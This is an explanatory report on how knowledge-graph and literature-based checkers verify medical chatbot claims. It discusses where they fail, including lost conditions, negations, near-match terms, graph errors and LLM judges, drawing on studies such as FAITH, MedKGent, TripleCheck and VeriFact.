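A plain triple records that a relation holds, but not when, for whom or how certainly. A checker can therefore find the right edge and still give the wrong verdict. Negated claims, misleading paths, near matches and incorrect edges also cause mistakes. In many of these cases, the checker misses a false or unsafe claim, so the reader gets no warning.

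### What a triple leaves out

Beta blockers are drugs that slow the heart. They prolong life in many people with stable heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly. But they can at first weaken the heartbeat further, so doctors should not start them during acute decompensation, a sudden worsening in which fluid often builds up in the lungs.

Suppose a chatbot writes:

> Once your heart failure is stable, your doctor may start you on a low dose of bisoprolol and raise it over several weeks. Large trials show that this beta blocker prolongs life in people whose left ventricle pumps weakly.

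An extractor might reduce this to (bisoprolol, may treat, heart failure). Very different advice would produce the same triple.

| Detail lost | In the answer | False or unsafe advice with the same triple |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | A low dose at first | Start on the full dose |
| Patient group | People whose left ventricle pumps weakly | It helps everyone with heart failure |
| Stage of disease | Once the condition is stable | Start it during a sudden worsening |
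| Timing | Raise the dose over several weeks | Double the dose every day |
| Strength of evidence | Large trials | Only a few case reports support it |
| Certainty | Your doctor may start it | It always works |

If the graph contains the triple, an exact lookup accepts all of this advice, even when a splitter such as MedScore has preserved the conditions.

A graph with a single entry for heart failure could contain both (beta blocker, may treat, heart failure) and (beta blocker, contraindicated with, heart failure). The first is true of stable disease and the second of acute decompensation. A rule that treats the two labels as incompatible could therefore reject a true claim.

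Alber and colleagues tried such a rule in their screen for harmful text, described in the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They listed by hand pairs of relations that should never both hold between the same two concepts, such as "may treat" and "contraindication". The screen ranked relation labels by how closely they matched a claim's wording, then removed any that were incompatible with the best match. The rule raised the F1 for single triples only from 0.804 to 0.805. The researchers left it out of the final screen because hand-written lists become impractical in graphs with many relations.

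Such a rule can stop a contraindication edge from supporting a recommendation, which FAITH's comparison of labels may fail to do. But a checker that took every contraindication edge as proof against treatment would reject the chatbot's sound advice about stable heart failure. If "may treat" always took precedence, the checker would accept advice to start the drug in an emergency. When a graph contains both edges, it would be safer to show both and explain that the answer depends on the stage of the disease.

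Even when the graph has a concept for each fact about a patient, a checker can miss that a treatment is unsafe for that patient. *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (Parekh, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of lisinopril, a common first choice for high blood pressure. Doctors avoid it in patients with narrowed arteries to both kidneys, for whom amlodipine is a better choice. If a chatbot recommends lisinopril to such a patient, the checker may extract only (lisinopril, treats, hypertension) and find it in the graph. The contraindication is in the graph too, but the checker doesn't look it up because the extracted triple leaves out the narrowed arteries.

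Age can also change what a fact means. Ahmed, Firoozbakht and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoMedKG*, point out that a symptom may suggest one disease at age 3 and another at age 13. PrimeKG has about 4 million edges, but none records at what age or at what point in a disease a finding appears.

Developers discard some of the context that UMLS contains. Zeng and colleagues reviewed 25 studies that used UMLS with language models, mostly to answer medical questions, and found that 88% converted it into plain triples. Almost all used only the names and relations tables, two of the 23 in UMLS, and ignored definitions and other attributes.

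### Checking what is not true

Aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke (bleeding in or around the brain) and can make the bleeding worse. Graphs rarely record that a drug does not treat a disease, because they contain almost no negative facts. Alber and colleagues note that the only exceptions are labels with a negative meaning, such as "contraindicated in". A checker must therefore infer that aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke from the absence of (aspirin, may treat, haemorrhagic stroke).

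An early version of the screen gave wrong verdicts on negated claims. Its embedding model tended to match "does not treat" to "may treat", so the screen looked for the positive triple, failed to find it and flagged a true claim as harmful. Alber and colleagues fixed this with spaCy, a language-processing program that detects negations. The screen still looks up the positive triple, but it reverses the verdict if the claim contains a negation.

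The table shows the effect on single triples. The last two rows use the share of harmful triples implied by the reported figures, about 70%.

| | Without negation detection | With negation detection |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.797 | 0.824 |
| Recall | 0.746 | 0.740 |
| Harmless triples flagged, per 1,000 triples (derived) | 133 | 111 |
| Harmful triples missed, per 1,000 triples (derived) | 178 | 182 |

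The fix prevented about 22 false rejections for every four additional errors it missed. That tradeoff was good in this test, but it depends on how complete the graph is. Because the screen reverses the verdict, it accepts a false denial when the graph lacks the fact being denied.

The reversed rule accepts a denial when the graph lacks the corresponding positive fact. If the graph covers a share *c* of the true facts, the rule accepts a share 1 − *c* of false denials, or 40% of them at 60% coverage. UMLS has no treatment link between appendectomy and appendicitis, so a screen that applied the rule to UMLS would accept the dangerous claim that "appendectomy does not treat appendicitis". A more cautious checker would reject a denial when the graph contains the positive fact and otherwise return "cannot verify", unless the graph has a complete list for that relation.

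Searching the medical literature doesn't easily solve the problem either. In *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?*, Wuehrl, Menchaca Resendiz and colleagues (2024) built BEAR-FACT, a collection of 1,448 medical claims from Twitter. Two annotators with experience of biomedical social media, but no medical training, searched PubMed for evidence on each claim. They found at least partial support for 62.4% of the claims and evidence against 6.7%. The other 30.9% were unverifiable. Zhou and colleagues tested FAITH on 300 claims from this collection.

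Evidence for negated claims was particularly hard to find. Most claims that one thing causes, treats or prevents another were supported, while most claims denying such a link were refuted or unverifiable. A graph built from the same literature would probably contain few negative facts too.

The label "unverifiable" partly reflects how hard the annotators looked. They gave up if three minutes of refining the search produced nothing. For about a fifth of the unverifiable claims, they were fairly or very confident that evidence existed.

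Wuehrl and colleagues also tested whether a program could predict from a claim's wording that the annotators would find no evidence. A checker could use this prediction to decide when to abstain. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on 80% of the claims and tested it on the rest. It recognised 18% of the unverifiable claims, and about half of its "unverifiable" labels were correct, which gives an F1 of only 0.27. Labelling every claim unverifiable would give an F1 above 0.45.

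A program that labelled every claim verifiable would do as well as RoBERTa, whose predictions for verifiable claims the researchers call reliable, because about 70% of the claims were verifiable and RoBERTa's F1 was 0.82. RoBERTa seems to have judged claims partly by how technical they sounded. It labelled "NAC is contraindicated drug to pregnancy" verifiable, though annotators had found no evidence for it, and "fear causes a weakened immune system" unverifiable, though they had found evidence. Precise medical wording is a poor sign that evidence exists, although a newer model might make better predictions.

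### How false claims get through

A path can join a claim's two concepts without supporting the claim, as the path through the appendix did for appendicitis and incidental appendectomy. Such paths are very common in UMLS. Zeng and colleagues started from the concepts in a typical research question and followed every link outward. They reached thousands of concepts in two steps and more than a million, over a quarter of UMLS, in five. The existence of a path that long is therefore very weak evidence for a claim.

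The shortest path isn't necessarily the best evidence either. Zeng and colleagues gave Qwen language models paths from UMLS to help them answer exam questions, and longer paths between question and answer helped more. They suggest that the intermediate concepts helped the models distinguish a supported answer from one that was only nearby in the graph. They did not test fact-checking, but the result is a reason to question FAITH's use of the shortest path alone.

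A checker that accepts similar terms can also miss an important difference between them. Lisinopril can cause hyperkalaemia, which is high potassium in the blood. If a chatbot warns of hypokalaemia, which is low potassium, the checker may match the warning to the stored fact about hyperkalaemia. The patient might then take potassium supplements, which could be dangerous.

Linkers can match a term to the wrong concept. *Medical Concept Normalization in a Low-Resource Setting* (2024) describes a linker that matched the German word for uric acid to the substance instead of the correct concept, a measurement of it. In 170 cases, the linker chose a parent or child of the correct concept. In 21 others, it mishandled a negation and chose a concept with the opposite meaning.

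A true fact can appear to support a false claim when the linker matches a term to a broader concept. For example, doctors use aspirin after many strokes caused by a blocked blood vessel. If the graph records only that aspirin may treat stroke, and the linker matches "haemorrhagic stroke" (bleeding in the brain) to "stroke", the checker will accept the false claim that aspirin treats haemorrhagic stroke.

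Finally, the edge may be out of date. Doctors were taught to avoid beta blockers in heart failure altogether until trials in the 1990s showed that the drugs benefit many patients. If a graph still contained the old contraindication without a date, a checker could reject current advice.

Ahmed and colleagues measured how old the evidence was for the edges in their graph, ChronoMedKG. About 24% of the edges relied on studies more than 20 years old, and 27% had evidence from the past five years. An old study can still be right, but reviewers can use the dates to decide which facts to check first. PrimeKG's edges have no dates or links to individual papers.

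### Errors in UMLS

Some links in UMLS are wrong or contradict each other. Wallace, Bajracharya and colleagues (*Pruning Cycles in UMLS Metathesaurus*, 2024) discovered this when they searched for patients with any condition narrower than "nervous system disorder" and the results included heart failure and burn injury.

A verdict can be wrong when the graph's hierarchy contains cycles. In a sound hierarchy, a program that keeps moving to narrower concepts never returns to its starting point. In UMLS, however, "deafness" and "hearing problem" were each listed as narrower than the other. A checker that applies facts about a general disease to its subtypes could follow such links and apply a fact about nervous system disorders to heart failure.

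Wallace and colleagues started from 1,404 common clinical concepts in UMLS and found 15,896 cycles. The shortest and most common kind, with 6,014 examples, was a pair of concepts each listed as narrower than the other. The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 which direction was correct and removed the links it judged wrong. After three rounds, 5,211 cycles remained.

These counts overstate the number of wrong links, because one bad link can belong to many cycles. Removing links from the shortest cycles also eliminated more than half of the longer cycles. GPT-3.5 may also have removed some correct links.

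One cause is the way UMLS combines vocabularies. *Reuse of terminological resources for efficient ontological engineering in Life Sciences* (2009) explains that the source vocabularies don't all classify terms by the same criteria, so their hierarchies can conflict when merged. It gives the example of chronic childhood arthritis, which was both its own parent and its own child.

Merging names can also cause errors. The 2009AA release of UMLS gave "joint" and "set of joints" the same concept identifier, although the anatomy vocabulary that supplied both terms treats them as different things (Jiménez-Ruiz, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2011, *Logic-based assessment of the compatibility of UMLS ontology sources*).

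They then used the shared identifiers to combine that vocabulary with the NCI Thesaurus. A logic program found that this made more than 15,000 entries self-contradictory. For example, one vocabulary classes lymphokines, a group of immune-system molecules, as proteins. The other classes therapeutic lymphokines as drugs and allows nothing to be both a protein and a drug. Some contradictions came from wrongly merged names and others from real disagreements between the vocabularies. As with cycles, one mistake can produce many contradictions.

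Source vocabularies also contain errors. *Detecting Role Errors in the Gene Hierarchy of the NCI Thesaurus* (2008) reports that about 75% of the audited gene concepts had missing, incorrect or incomplete relationships. The auditors' corrections made the hierarchy more reliable. The audit covered only genes, so it is a poor guide to today's links between drugs and diseases. Estimating the error rate for those links would require experts to review a random sample.

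### True claims that mislead

An answer can mislead a patient even if every claim in it is true. Suppose someone with a stomach ulcer asks about a headache, and a chatbot replies that ibuprofen relieves pain, reduces fever and is available without a prescription. A checker could confirm all three claims and give the answer a perfect score, although ibuprofen can make an ulcer bleed.

Checkers such as FAITH score only the claims an answer contains. To detect an omission, a checker needs a list of what the answer should have included. It could get part of this list from the graph by looking up the contraindications of every drug the answer recommends. But a drug may have many contraindications, and an answer that listed them all would be hard to read. The checker would need a way to select the ones that matter to the person asking.

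Some claims can only be checked against facts about the patient, which a general graph does not contain. UMLS may record that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy, but not whether the woman using the chatbot is pregnant. It also cannot confirm that "your kidney function is normal" or that "you took this drug last year without problems". A checker needs the patient's records for such claims.

### Adding conditions and sources to the edges

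Many of these problems come from storing facts as plain triples, where each fact is only an edge between two nodes. A graph's builders can instead give a fact its own node, with an identifier, the conditions under which it holds and links to its sources. Computer scientists call this reification.

Mumtaz, Noor and Ahmed built a small cardiology graph of this kind in *Framework for Grounding Healthcare LLMs in a Causal Knowledge Graph* (2026). It contains 257 facts about 117 diseases, drugs and other items. Each fact has fields for the patient population, timing, level of evidence and degree of confidence. Edges link the facts to 15 sources, and two medical annotators reviewed the graph's items.

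The researchers generated 80 patient scenarios from the graph and gave each one to GPT-5.4 in four versions, with different kinds of context. Seven runs failed, leaving 313 responses to score. The table compares three of the four versions.

| | No graph | Plain knowledge graph | Graph with causes, evidence and safety context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected treatment chosen | 94.8% | 87.3% | 88.6% |
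| Claims not in the retrieved facts | – | 25.9% | 11.4% |
| Side effects identified (F1) | – | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Contraindications identified (10 scenarios) | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The richer graph more than halved the share of unsupported claims compared with the plain one. Treatment choices scored lower with it than with no graph, mostly because of how they were scored. In some scenarios the evidence was deliberately insufficient, and GPT-5.4 correctly recognised this, but with any of the graphs it got no credit for its choice of treatment there. The reported figures imply that with the richest graph it chose correctly in all 70 of the other scenarios.

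The drop in contraindications came from two scenarios in which GPT-5.4 recommended a suitable drug, amlodipine, but left the contraindication field empty. The scoring program required the field to mention pregnancy, which ruled out one of the other drugs. Mumtaz and colleagues think GPT-5.4 took the field to mean contraindications of amlodipine itself.

The pilot shows that a model can use detailed facts when it is given them. It is much weaker evidence about checking ordinary medical answers, because the scenarios, the supplied facts and the expected answers all came from the same graph. A true claim from outside the 257 facts would count as unsupported. A checker for chatbots must also extract claims from free text, which the scoring program did not have to do because GPT-5.4 returned the identifiers of the facts it used.

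Larger graphs with more context already exist. *LingShu* (2026), which combines traditional Chinese medicine with modern biomedicine, can attach a disease or population to a triple. ChronoMedKG contains 460,497 triples, each with a reference to a paper and nearly all with a supporting quotation. Language models extracted the triples, and the developers kept only those that at least two models had found in the same document.

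Extra detail creates new chances for error. Ahmed and colleagues compared ChronoMedKG's ages of disease onset with those in Orphadata, a database of rare diseases. ChronoMedKG's age range fell within Orphadata's for only 50.1% of the diseases. The researchers report 92.7% accuracy because they also accept most other differences, such as neighbouring life stages or partly overlapping ranges. They judged the remaining 7.3% plainly wrong.

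Adding ages and disease stages to a graph creates new gaps. Only 24.5% of ChronoMedKG's triples include an age of onset, and only 16.4% include a disease stage. If a graph contained 60% of the relevant facts and had an age for a quarter of those, it could check the age in only 15% of claims that mention one. Even a correct age range describes a population, so a patient whose symptoms began earlier may still have the disease.

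The clearest evidence that conditions help comes from Parekh and colleagues, whose program adds a list of conditions to each triple. For example, the triple linking hypertension to lisinopril applies only if the patient is not pregnant and does not have narrowed arteries to both kidneys. A language model compares the conditions with the question, and the program ignores any triple whose conditions the question contradicts. On 100 questions in which a detail about the patient changed the answer, GPT-5.2 answered 82% correctly with this filter and 57% without it.

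The test was small, and the program answered questions rather than checking claims. It also received the articles that contained the answers. Three annotators with medical expertise reviewed 30 of the questions and agreed on the answer's accuracy for only two-thirds of them.

If the question doesn't mention a condition, the program keeps the edge. A woman who asks about high blood pressure without saying she is pregnant could still get lisinopril as an answer. A checker using the same graph could instead print the unresolved conditions with its verdict, such as "supported, unless you are pregnant or have narrowed kidney arteries".

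## Can other graphs, the literature or language models fill the gaps?

Other graphs, the literature and language models can each fill some of the gaps. Searching the medical literature looks like the most useful addition, because papers contain many of the treatment and symptom facts that UMLS lacks. Recent language models can also judge many medical claims without a graph. But each source also introduces new mistakes. Some of these mistakes put a wrong fact where one was missing, and a wrong fact is harder to notice than a gap, which a checker can report.

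### A graph built from ten million abstracts

Experts add facts to a graph slowly, while a language model can read millions of papers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MedKGent*, used the open model Qwen2.5-32B to build a graph from 10 million PubMed abstracts published between 1975 and 2023. The process has four steps:

1. An existing tool, PubTator3, finds the genes, diseases, chemicals, gene variants, species and cell lines in an abstract and gives each a standard identifier.
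2. Qwen reads the abstract 50 times and chooses relations between these terms from a list of 12, such as "treat", "cause", "prevent" and "associate".
3. The share of readings that produce a triple becomes its confidence score. The program discards triples that score below 0.6.
4. The program adds the remaining triples to the graph in order of publication, with the date and the paper's identifier.

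If a later paper repeats a triple, its confidence rises. With an old score *s* and a new score *s*′, the result is

1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *s*′),

so scores of 0.7 and 0.9 combine to give 0.97.

The finished graph has 156,275 concepts and 2,971,384 edges. It has less than a twentieth as many concepts as UMLS, but its edges describe how concepts affect one another, and a reader can trace each edge to the papers it came from.

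To measure accuracy, Zhang and colleagues had two other language models compare 83,438 extracted triples with their source abstracts. GPT-4.1 rated 85.4% of them correct or likely correct, and DeepSeek-v3 88.1%. Two annotators with PhDs each accepted more than 86% of a sample of 2,767 triples.

These figures measure how accurately Qwen read the abstracts, not how many edges are medically true. A triple can match its abstract and still be wrong if later trials overturned the finding. The figures also describe the 8.9 million triples that Qwen extracted, before the program merged repeats. Correct triples probably recur more often than misreadings, so merging would raise the share of wrong ones. If 87% of the extracted triples were correct, and each correct triple appeared 3.5 times on average while each wrong one appeared 1.5 times, merging would leave about 3 million edges, close to the real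 total, and about a quarter would be wrong.

The confidence formula treats each paper as independent evidence. Three abstracts that each score 0.6 give a combined confidence of 0.94, even if all three describe the same small trial.

The graph also keeps only one relation for each pair of concepts. Painkillers treat headaches but can also cause them when taken too often, and the graph can record only one of these facts. None of the 12 relations means "contraindicated". PubTator3's six categories also don't include operations, so the graph cannot supply the missing link between appendicitis and appendectomy.

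Whether wider coverage justifies the extra errors depends on how a developer handles those errors. Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. A curated graph contains 30% of the true claims and none of the false ones, so the checker accepts 285 claims and abstains on 715. A machine-built graph contains 70% of the true claims but also 10% of the false ones, so the checker accepts 670 claims and abstains on 330. The machine-built graph leaves less than half as many claims for a person to check, but the checker accepts five false ones. A developer could use both graphs and label each verdict as based on a curated or machine-built edge, so that readers know when no expert has reviewed the fact.

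### Predicting the missing edges

Graph completion means predicting a graph's missing edges from its existing ones. TransE is one method for this. A newer method has a language model propose the missing fact. Some proposals will be wrong, so developers often look for a text that supports a new edge before adding it.

*When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (Kang, Fu and Zhao, 2026) tested whether this safeguard works. The researchers used general questions about Freebase and randomly deleted some of the edges needed to answer them. One program, GoG, let a language model supply the missing edges from memory. Their own program, TGComplete, searched 6,040 Wikipedia articles and added an edge only if it judged that the text supported it. The researchers knew which edges they had deleted, so they could check which new ones were right.

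Across the main tests, 76% to 96% of the correct edges had no supporting passage, even after a search of every article. In one test, which looked for both terms within 50 words of each other, 96% of both the correct and the incorrect edges lacked support, so a missing passage did not indicate that an edge was wrong. In the two tests with the most deletions, 24% and 50% of the edges that TGComplete rejected were correct.

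Checking the text did improve the edges that TGComplete accepted. In the same two tests, 15% and 21% of them matched a deleted fact, compared with 3% and 14% for GoG. The strict matching may have missed some true edges, but a medical checker could not rely on edges of this quality.

The gap may be smaller in medicine. Many Freebase facts are database entries that nobody would write as a sentence, while a paper about a drug usually names the disease it treats. Kang and colleagues also required one passage to state the whole fact, used a small language model and searched only Wikipedia. PubMed would offer far more text on a medical claim, although a fact that can be inferred only by combining two papers could still fail the test.

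Edges that a language model proposes from memory can also mislead readers, because they look like recorded facts when the checker is only comparing one model's answer with another's. Predicted edges are better used as suggestions for curators or to help choose which claims to check in the literature.

### Searching the literature when the graph has nothing

A checker can also keep its graph unchanged and search for text whenever the graph lacks a claim. González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek (2025) built such a system at the drug company Novo Nordisk and describe it in *TripleCheck*. It checks answers that a language model wrote using retrieved documents, and it doesn't change the answers' wording.

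TripleCheck first uses GPT-4.1 to split the answer into triples, while a separate program looks for medical terms and the relations between them. TripleCheck merges their results, expands abbreviations and links the terms to its graph. It then makes two independent checks.

TripleCheck extracts triples from the retrieved documents and looks for one identical to the claim's. If it finds none, a language model reads the documents and decides whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither.

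TripleCheck looks for the triple or a close variant in a private graph built automatically from papers, patents and clinical trials. If it finds neither, it collects documents that mention both terms, and the language model judges those in the same way. If the graph lacks one of the terms, TripleCheck skips the search for a matching triple, but the model can still compare the claim with text.

The two checks lead to one of four labels.

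| Label | In the retrieved documents | In the graph or its linked texts | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | Yes | Yes | Established and properly sourced |
| Supported by graph only | No | Yes | The answer lacks a source for the claim |
| Supported by context only | Yes | No | New finding, or a gap in the graph |
| Unsupported | No | No | Possible invention |

TripleCheck adds a separate warning if either source contradicts the claim.

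The graph might have no edge between dry cough and bronchiectasis, but the text search could find a paper that lists dry cough among the symptoms. It would also easily find papers on appendectomy as a treatment for appendicitis. Text search is a better remedy for missing edges than a longer path through the graph, because the model reads a sentence about the claimed relation instead of inferring the relation from a shared body part.

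González and colleagues tested TripleCheck on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims labelled as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. TripleCheck reached an F1 of 0.70. PubMedBERT, a much smaller model, reached 0.79 after training on general and medical sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, but only 0.63 without the medical pairs. Neither system had trained on SciFact.

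We can infer little about the graph's value from the F1 score. To compare TripleCheck's labels with SciFact's, the researchers counted a claim as supported only if the retrieved documents supported every triple in it, so support from the graph alone did not count.

TripleCheck's graph supported about 10% of the claims that SciFact marks as unsupported or contradicted. One of these claims was that vitamin B12 deficiency raises blood levels of homocysteine, an amino acid. This is well established, but the document supplied with the claim did not confirm it, so a checker that used only that document would have rejected a true claim.

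The graph may have been wrong about some of the 10%. The researchers inspected these claims themselves but do not report how many they confirmed. Where a paper contradicts a claim that the graph supports, the error could be in the graph.

One biomedical researcher reviewed 30 of the SciFact claims with TripleCheck's evidence. They took "supported by graph only" as a sign of a poor document search rather than a doubtful claim, and saw the graph as the more objective source. That trust could be misplaced, since programs extracted this graph from text and can get a paper's findings wrong. Showing the sentence behind each edge would help.

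### Finding two terms in the same abstract

A simpler use of the literature is to count the papers that mention both terms of a claim. In *From knowledge generation to knowledge verification*, Hamed, Crimi and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT generate thousands of pairs linking a disease to a drug, a gene or a symptom. They first looked for each term in an ontology, such as one for diseases or chemicals. Because these ontologies don't link diseases to drugs, for example, the researchers then searched PubMed abstracts for each pair. The table gives the results.

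| Pair | Number generated | Drug, gene or symptom found in the ontology | Pair found in abstracts from 2009–2014 | Pair found in abstracts from 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease and drug | 2,625 | 91% | 86% | 90% |
| Disease and gene | 5,008 | 80% | 83% | 89% |
| Disease and symptom | 5,466 | 61% | 49% | 62% |

Symptoms had the worst results on both tests, largely because ChatGPT worded them differently from the ontology. It wrote "itchy blisters" where the ontology has "blister", and "sad mood" where it has "depression". The literature therefore fills fewer gaps for symptoms than for drugs unless the checker can also match everyday language.

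Hamed and colleagues follow the open-world assumption, so they call a pair that they did not find "unverified", not false. But they call a pair "verified" if a single abstract contains both terms, so a wrong pair can pass. Their own sample of ChatGPT's output lists breast cancer, asthma and high cholesterol beside carbamazepine, zidovudine and fluoxetine, which are drugs for epilepsy, HIV and depression. An abstract about depression in women with breast cancer would "verify" a link between breast cancer and fluoxetine. TripleCheck avoids this mistake by having a model read the text, which takes more computing time.

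Reading the text can also go wrong if the search finds the wrong papers. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (Deka and Singh, 2026) compared several kinds of checker on claims from five medical and health collections. PubMed searches helped language models check claims based on research papers, including those in SciFact, but could mislead them about broader public health claims. Small classifiers trained on medical text gave the best verdicts but no supporting evidence. Deka and Singh conclude that a checker should search only when a search is likely to help. PubMed is a good place to check a claim about a drug's effect on blood pressure, but a guideline or public health website would be better for advice on when to see a doctor.

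### Claims about one patient

Claims about a particular patient need that patient's own records, and two recent systems use them.

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) checks summaries of hospital stays against the patient's notes. It splits both into short statements and finds the notes most relevant to each statement in the summary. Llama 3.1 then decides whether those notes support the statement, contradict it or do not address it. In one example, a summary stated that doctors had put a patient on a breathing machine because of worsening septic shock, a severe reaction to infection. The checker rejected this because, according to the notes, they had done so for a procedure.

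Three clinicians labelled each of 13,290 statements about 100 patients. VeriFact's labels matched their combined verdict up to 92.7% of the time, while the clinicians agreed with one another at most 88.5% of the time. The comparison favours VeriFact, because a combined verdict varies less than a single clinician's. Most of the statements were also easy to judge. Where at least one clinician had chosen "not supported", agreement among the clinicians was only 31% to 34%, so even experts often disagreed about the claims that a checker most needs to catch.

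*CuraView* (Ye, Kong and colleagues, 2026) instead turns each patient's record into a small knowledge graph. It separates sentences that the record contradicts from those that the record neither supports nor contradicts. On 50 test patients, it found 90.9% of the contradicted sentences with a precision of 76.5%, for an F1 of 0.83. Two comparison methods without the graph reached F1 scores of about 0.64 and 0.63. The gain may not come entirely from the graph, because the researchers also trained CuraView's language model for the task.

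A smaller graph worked better here. When the researchers adapted the extraction instructions to medical records, the average graph shrank from 240 items to 58 and went from seven separate pieces to one. Detection improved by 43%, probably because many of the discarded items were noise.

A language model inserted the errors in this test, for example by changing a daily dose of aspirin from 81 to 325 milligrams. Mistakes that arise naturally may be subtler. Patient records also have gaps. The notes used for VeriFact came mainly from intensive care, but the doctors who wrote the original summaries had also seen other notes and spoken to patients. Even a perfectly accurate checker could not confirm what they learned only from those sources.

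### Language models as judges

A language model can also judge a claim from what it learned in training, without a graph or documents. In an early test by Alber and colleagues, GPT-4 had to answer "false" whenever it was unsure. Later tests measure this ability better.

Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026), in *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, gave GPT-4o 20 claims to check, mostly about the uses and dangers of drugs. Half were true. Its verdicts matched those of three pharmacists on all 20. This is encouraging but far from proof that GPT-4o is reliable, because a model that misjudged one claim in ten would still get all 20 right 12% of the time.

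In the same study, GPT-4o failed to detect a contradiction in its own answer to a woman who thought she might be pregnant while taking isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. One part of the answer advised stopping the drug after a positive pregnancy test, and another advised stopping at once, which the pharmacists considered essential. When GPT-4o then checked the answer, it marked every claim as true. Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o in September 2024, and a current model might well detect the contradiction.

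GPT-5.5, a newer model, does well at the narrower task of judging whether a cited text supports a claim. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), it agreed with physicians on 91.3% of 300 cited claims. Most disagreements were over claims that required a small inference. For example, one source advised against a drug if a patient's kidney function score was below 30, and the claim was that a patient with a score of 72 needed no change in dose. Physicians accepted 82% of such inferences, while GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. A strict model can therefore reject true claims because the exact fact is not written down, much like a graph with gaps.

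Agreement also depends heavily on the task, so a judge that does well on one set of cases can do badly on another. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared how physicians and versions of Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini scored whole clinical answers. On cases from an emergency department, Claude agreed with physicians 91% of the time, slightly more than physicians agreed with one another (88%). On a set of well-known diagnostic cases, Gemini agreed with physicians 68% of the time, but Claude and GPT-5 only 28% to 30% of the time.

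Most studies would not reveal such differences between models. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies, of which 36 used a GPT model as a judge and 27 used one as the only judge.

Checking claims with two models can reduce false alarms. *PanCanBench* (2026), a test of answers about pancreatic cancer, used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search and counted a claim as an error only if both rejected it. Suppose each model rejects 90% of false claims and 10% of true ones, and 5% of claims are false. With one model, only 32% of the rejected claims are false. If the models' mistakes are independent, requiring both to reject a claim raises this to 81%, but the share of false claims caught drops from 90% to 81%. The actual benefit is probably smaller, since the two models were trained on many of the same texts and will share some mistakes.

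### What a public graph adds to a strong model

A public graph may add little if recent models already know most of its facts. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested this in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (2026), using PrimeKG and questions from the MedQA exam. They gave four models facts from the graph in two ways. The simpler method added triples about the concepts nearest to the question. In the other, GPT-4.1 wrote a query for the graph and revised it if the search failed.

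| Model | No graph | Nearby triples | Written queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 71.3% | 69.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 91.3% | 92.0% |

Chance could explain each of the differences. The queries returned results 82% of the time, including correct facts, but those facts were evidently already in the models or unnecessary for their answers.

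The researchers then made up drugs and diseases, put facts about them in a graph and asked questions that no model could answer from memory. The same four models answered 21% to 23% of the questions correctly without the graph, about the rate expected from guessing among four options, and at least 98.7% with it.

New drugs fell between these extremes. Without a graph, the models matched 13 drugs approved in 2026 to the right conditions about 84% of the time, although most of the models were older than the approvals. Drug names contain clues, such as the ending "-drostat" for one that lowers blood pressure. The models failed most clearly on pivekimab sunirine, a treatment for a rare blood cancer. They got it right once in 12 attempts, whereas the graph supplied the right condition.

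This is good evidence against adding PrimeKG to a strong model to raise its exam scores. *MedKGent*, by contrast, reports that its graph improved the answers of all five models tested, raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MedQA from 59.9% to 68.3%. But those models were older, and a weaker model lacks more of the facts that a graph can supply. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru work for the company that makes the graph software they used. The company stands to gain from their advice to use graphs for private data, but their negative result goes against its interest.

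Neither experiment tested claim checking, and a graph that doesn't raise a model's average score could still catch a few of its mistakes. Suppose a chatbot makes 20 false claims in 1,000. A judge model catches eight but misses the other 12 because it learned the same misconception as the chatbot. If the graph contradicts three of those 12, the judge and graph together catch 11. Accuracy rises by only 0.3 percentage points, too little for a 200-question exam to detect, but one of those three claims might recommend a drug that is dangerous for the patient.

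*MedRAGChecker* provides a more direct but inconclusive comparison. In its first version, the graph could raise or lower the score from a text-based judge. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, adding the graph reduced the share of safety-related claims marked as contradicted for all four models tested, in one case from 42% to 24%. The paper treats a lower share as better, but the checker judged the same claims with and without the graph, so the answers had not become safer. The comparison also does not show whether the dropped flags were false alarms or real errors. The most useful experiment would have a graph, a literature search and a current frontier model judge the same chatbot claims, with clinicians' verdicts as the standard. Nobody seems to have published one yet.

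The case for a graph therefore rests on its independence and on a reader's ability to inspect it. Its independence is limited, because the public sources behind a graph are often in a model's training data, and a language model wrote the edges in MedKGent. Readers can inspect text as well as graphs. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, back their clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. A simple program can confirm that a quotation appears in its source, and a reader can see the dose, the patient group and any conditions that a triple would leave out. Deciding whether the quotation supports the claim still takes judgement, and the study used several language models for that step.

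Graphs have a clearer advantage for facts that a model could not have learned, such as which drugs a hospital stocks or which ones its committee has restricted. In Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's test, which mixed known facts with invented ones, a database lookup with no language model answered every question correctly. But the questions suited a lookup, and the researchers had put all the answers in the graph. A hospital that maintains its drug list can come close to those conditions, so its checker could reasonably treat a drug missing from the list as not stocked.
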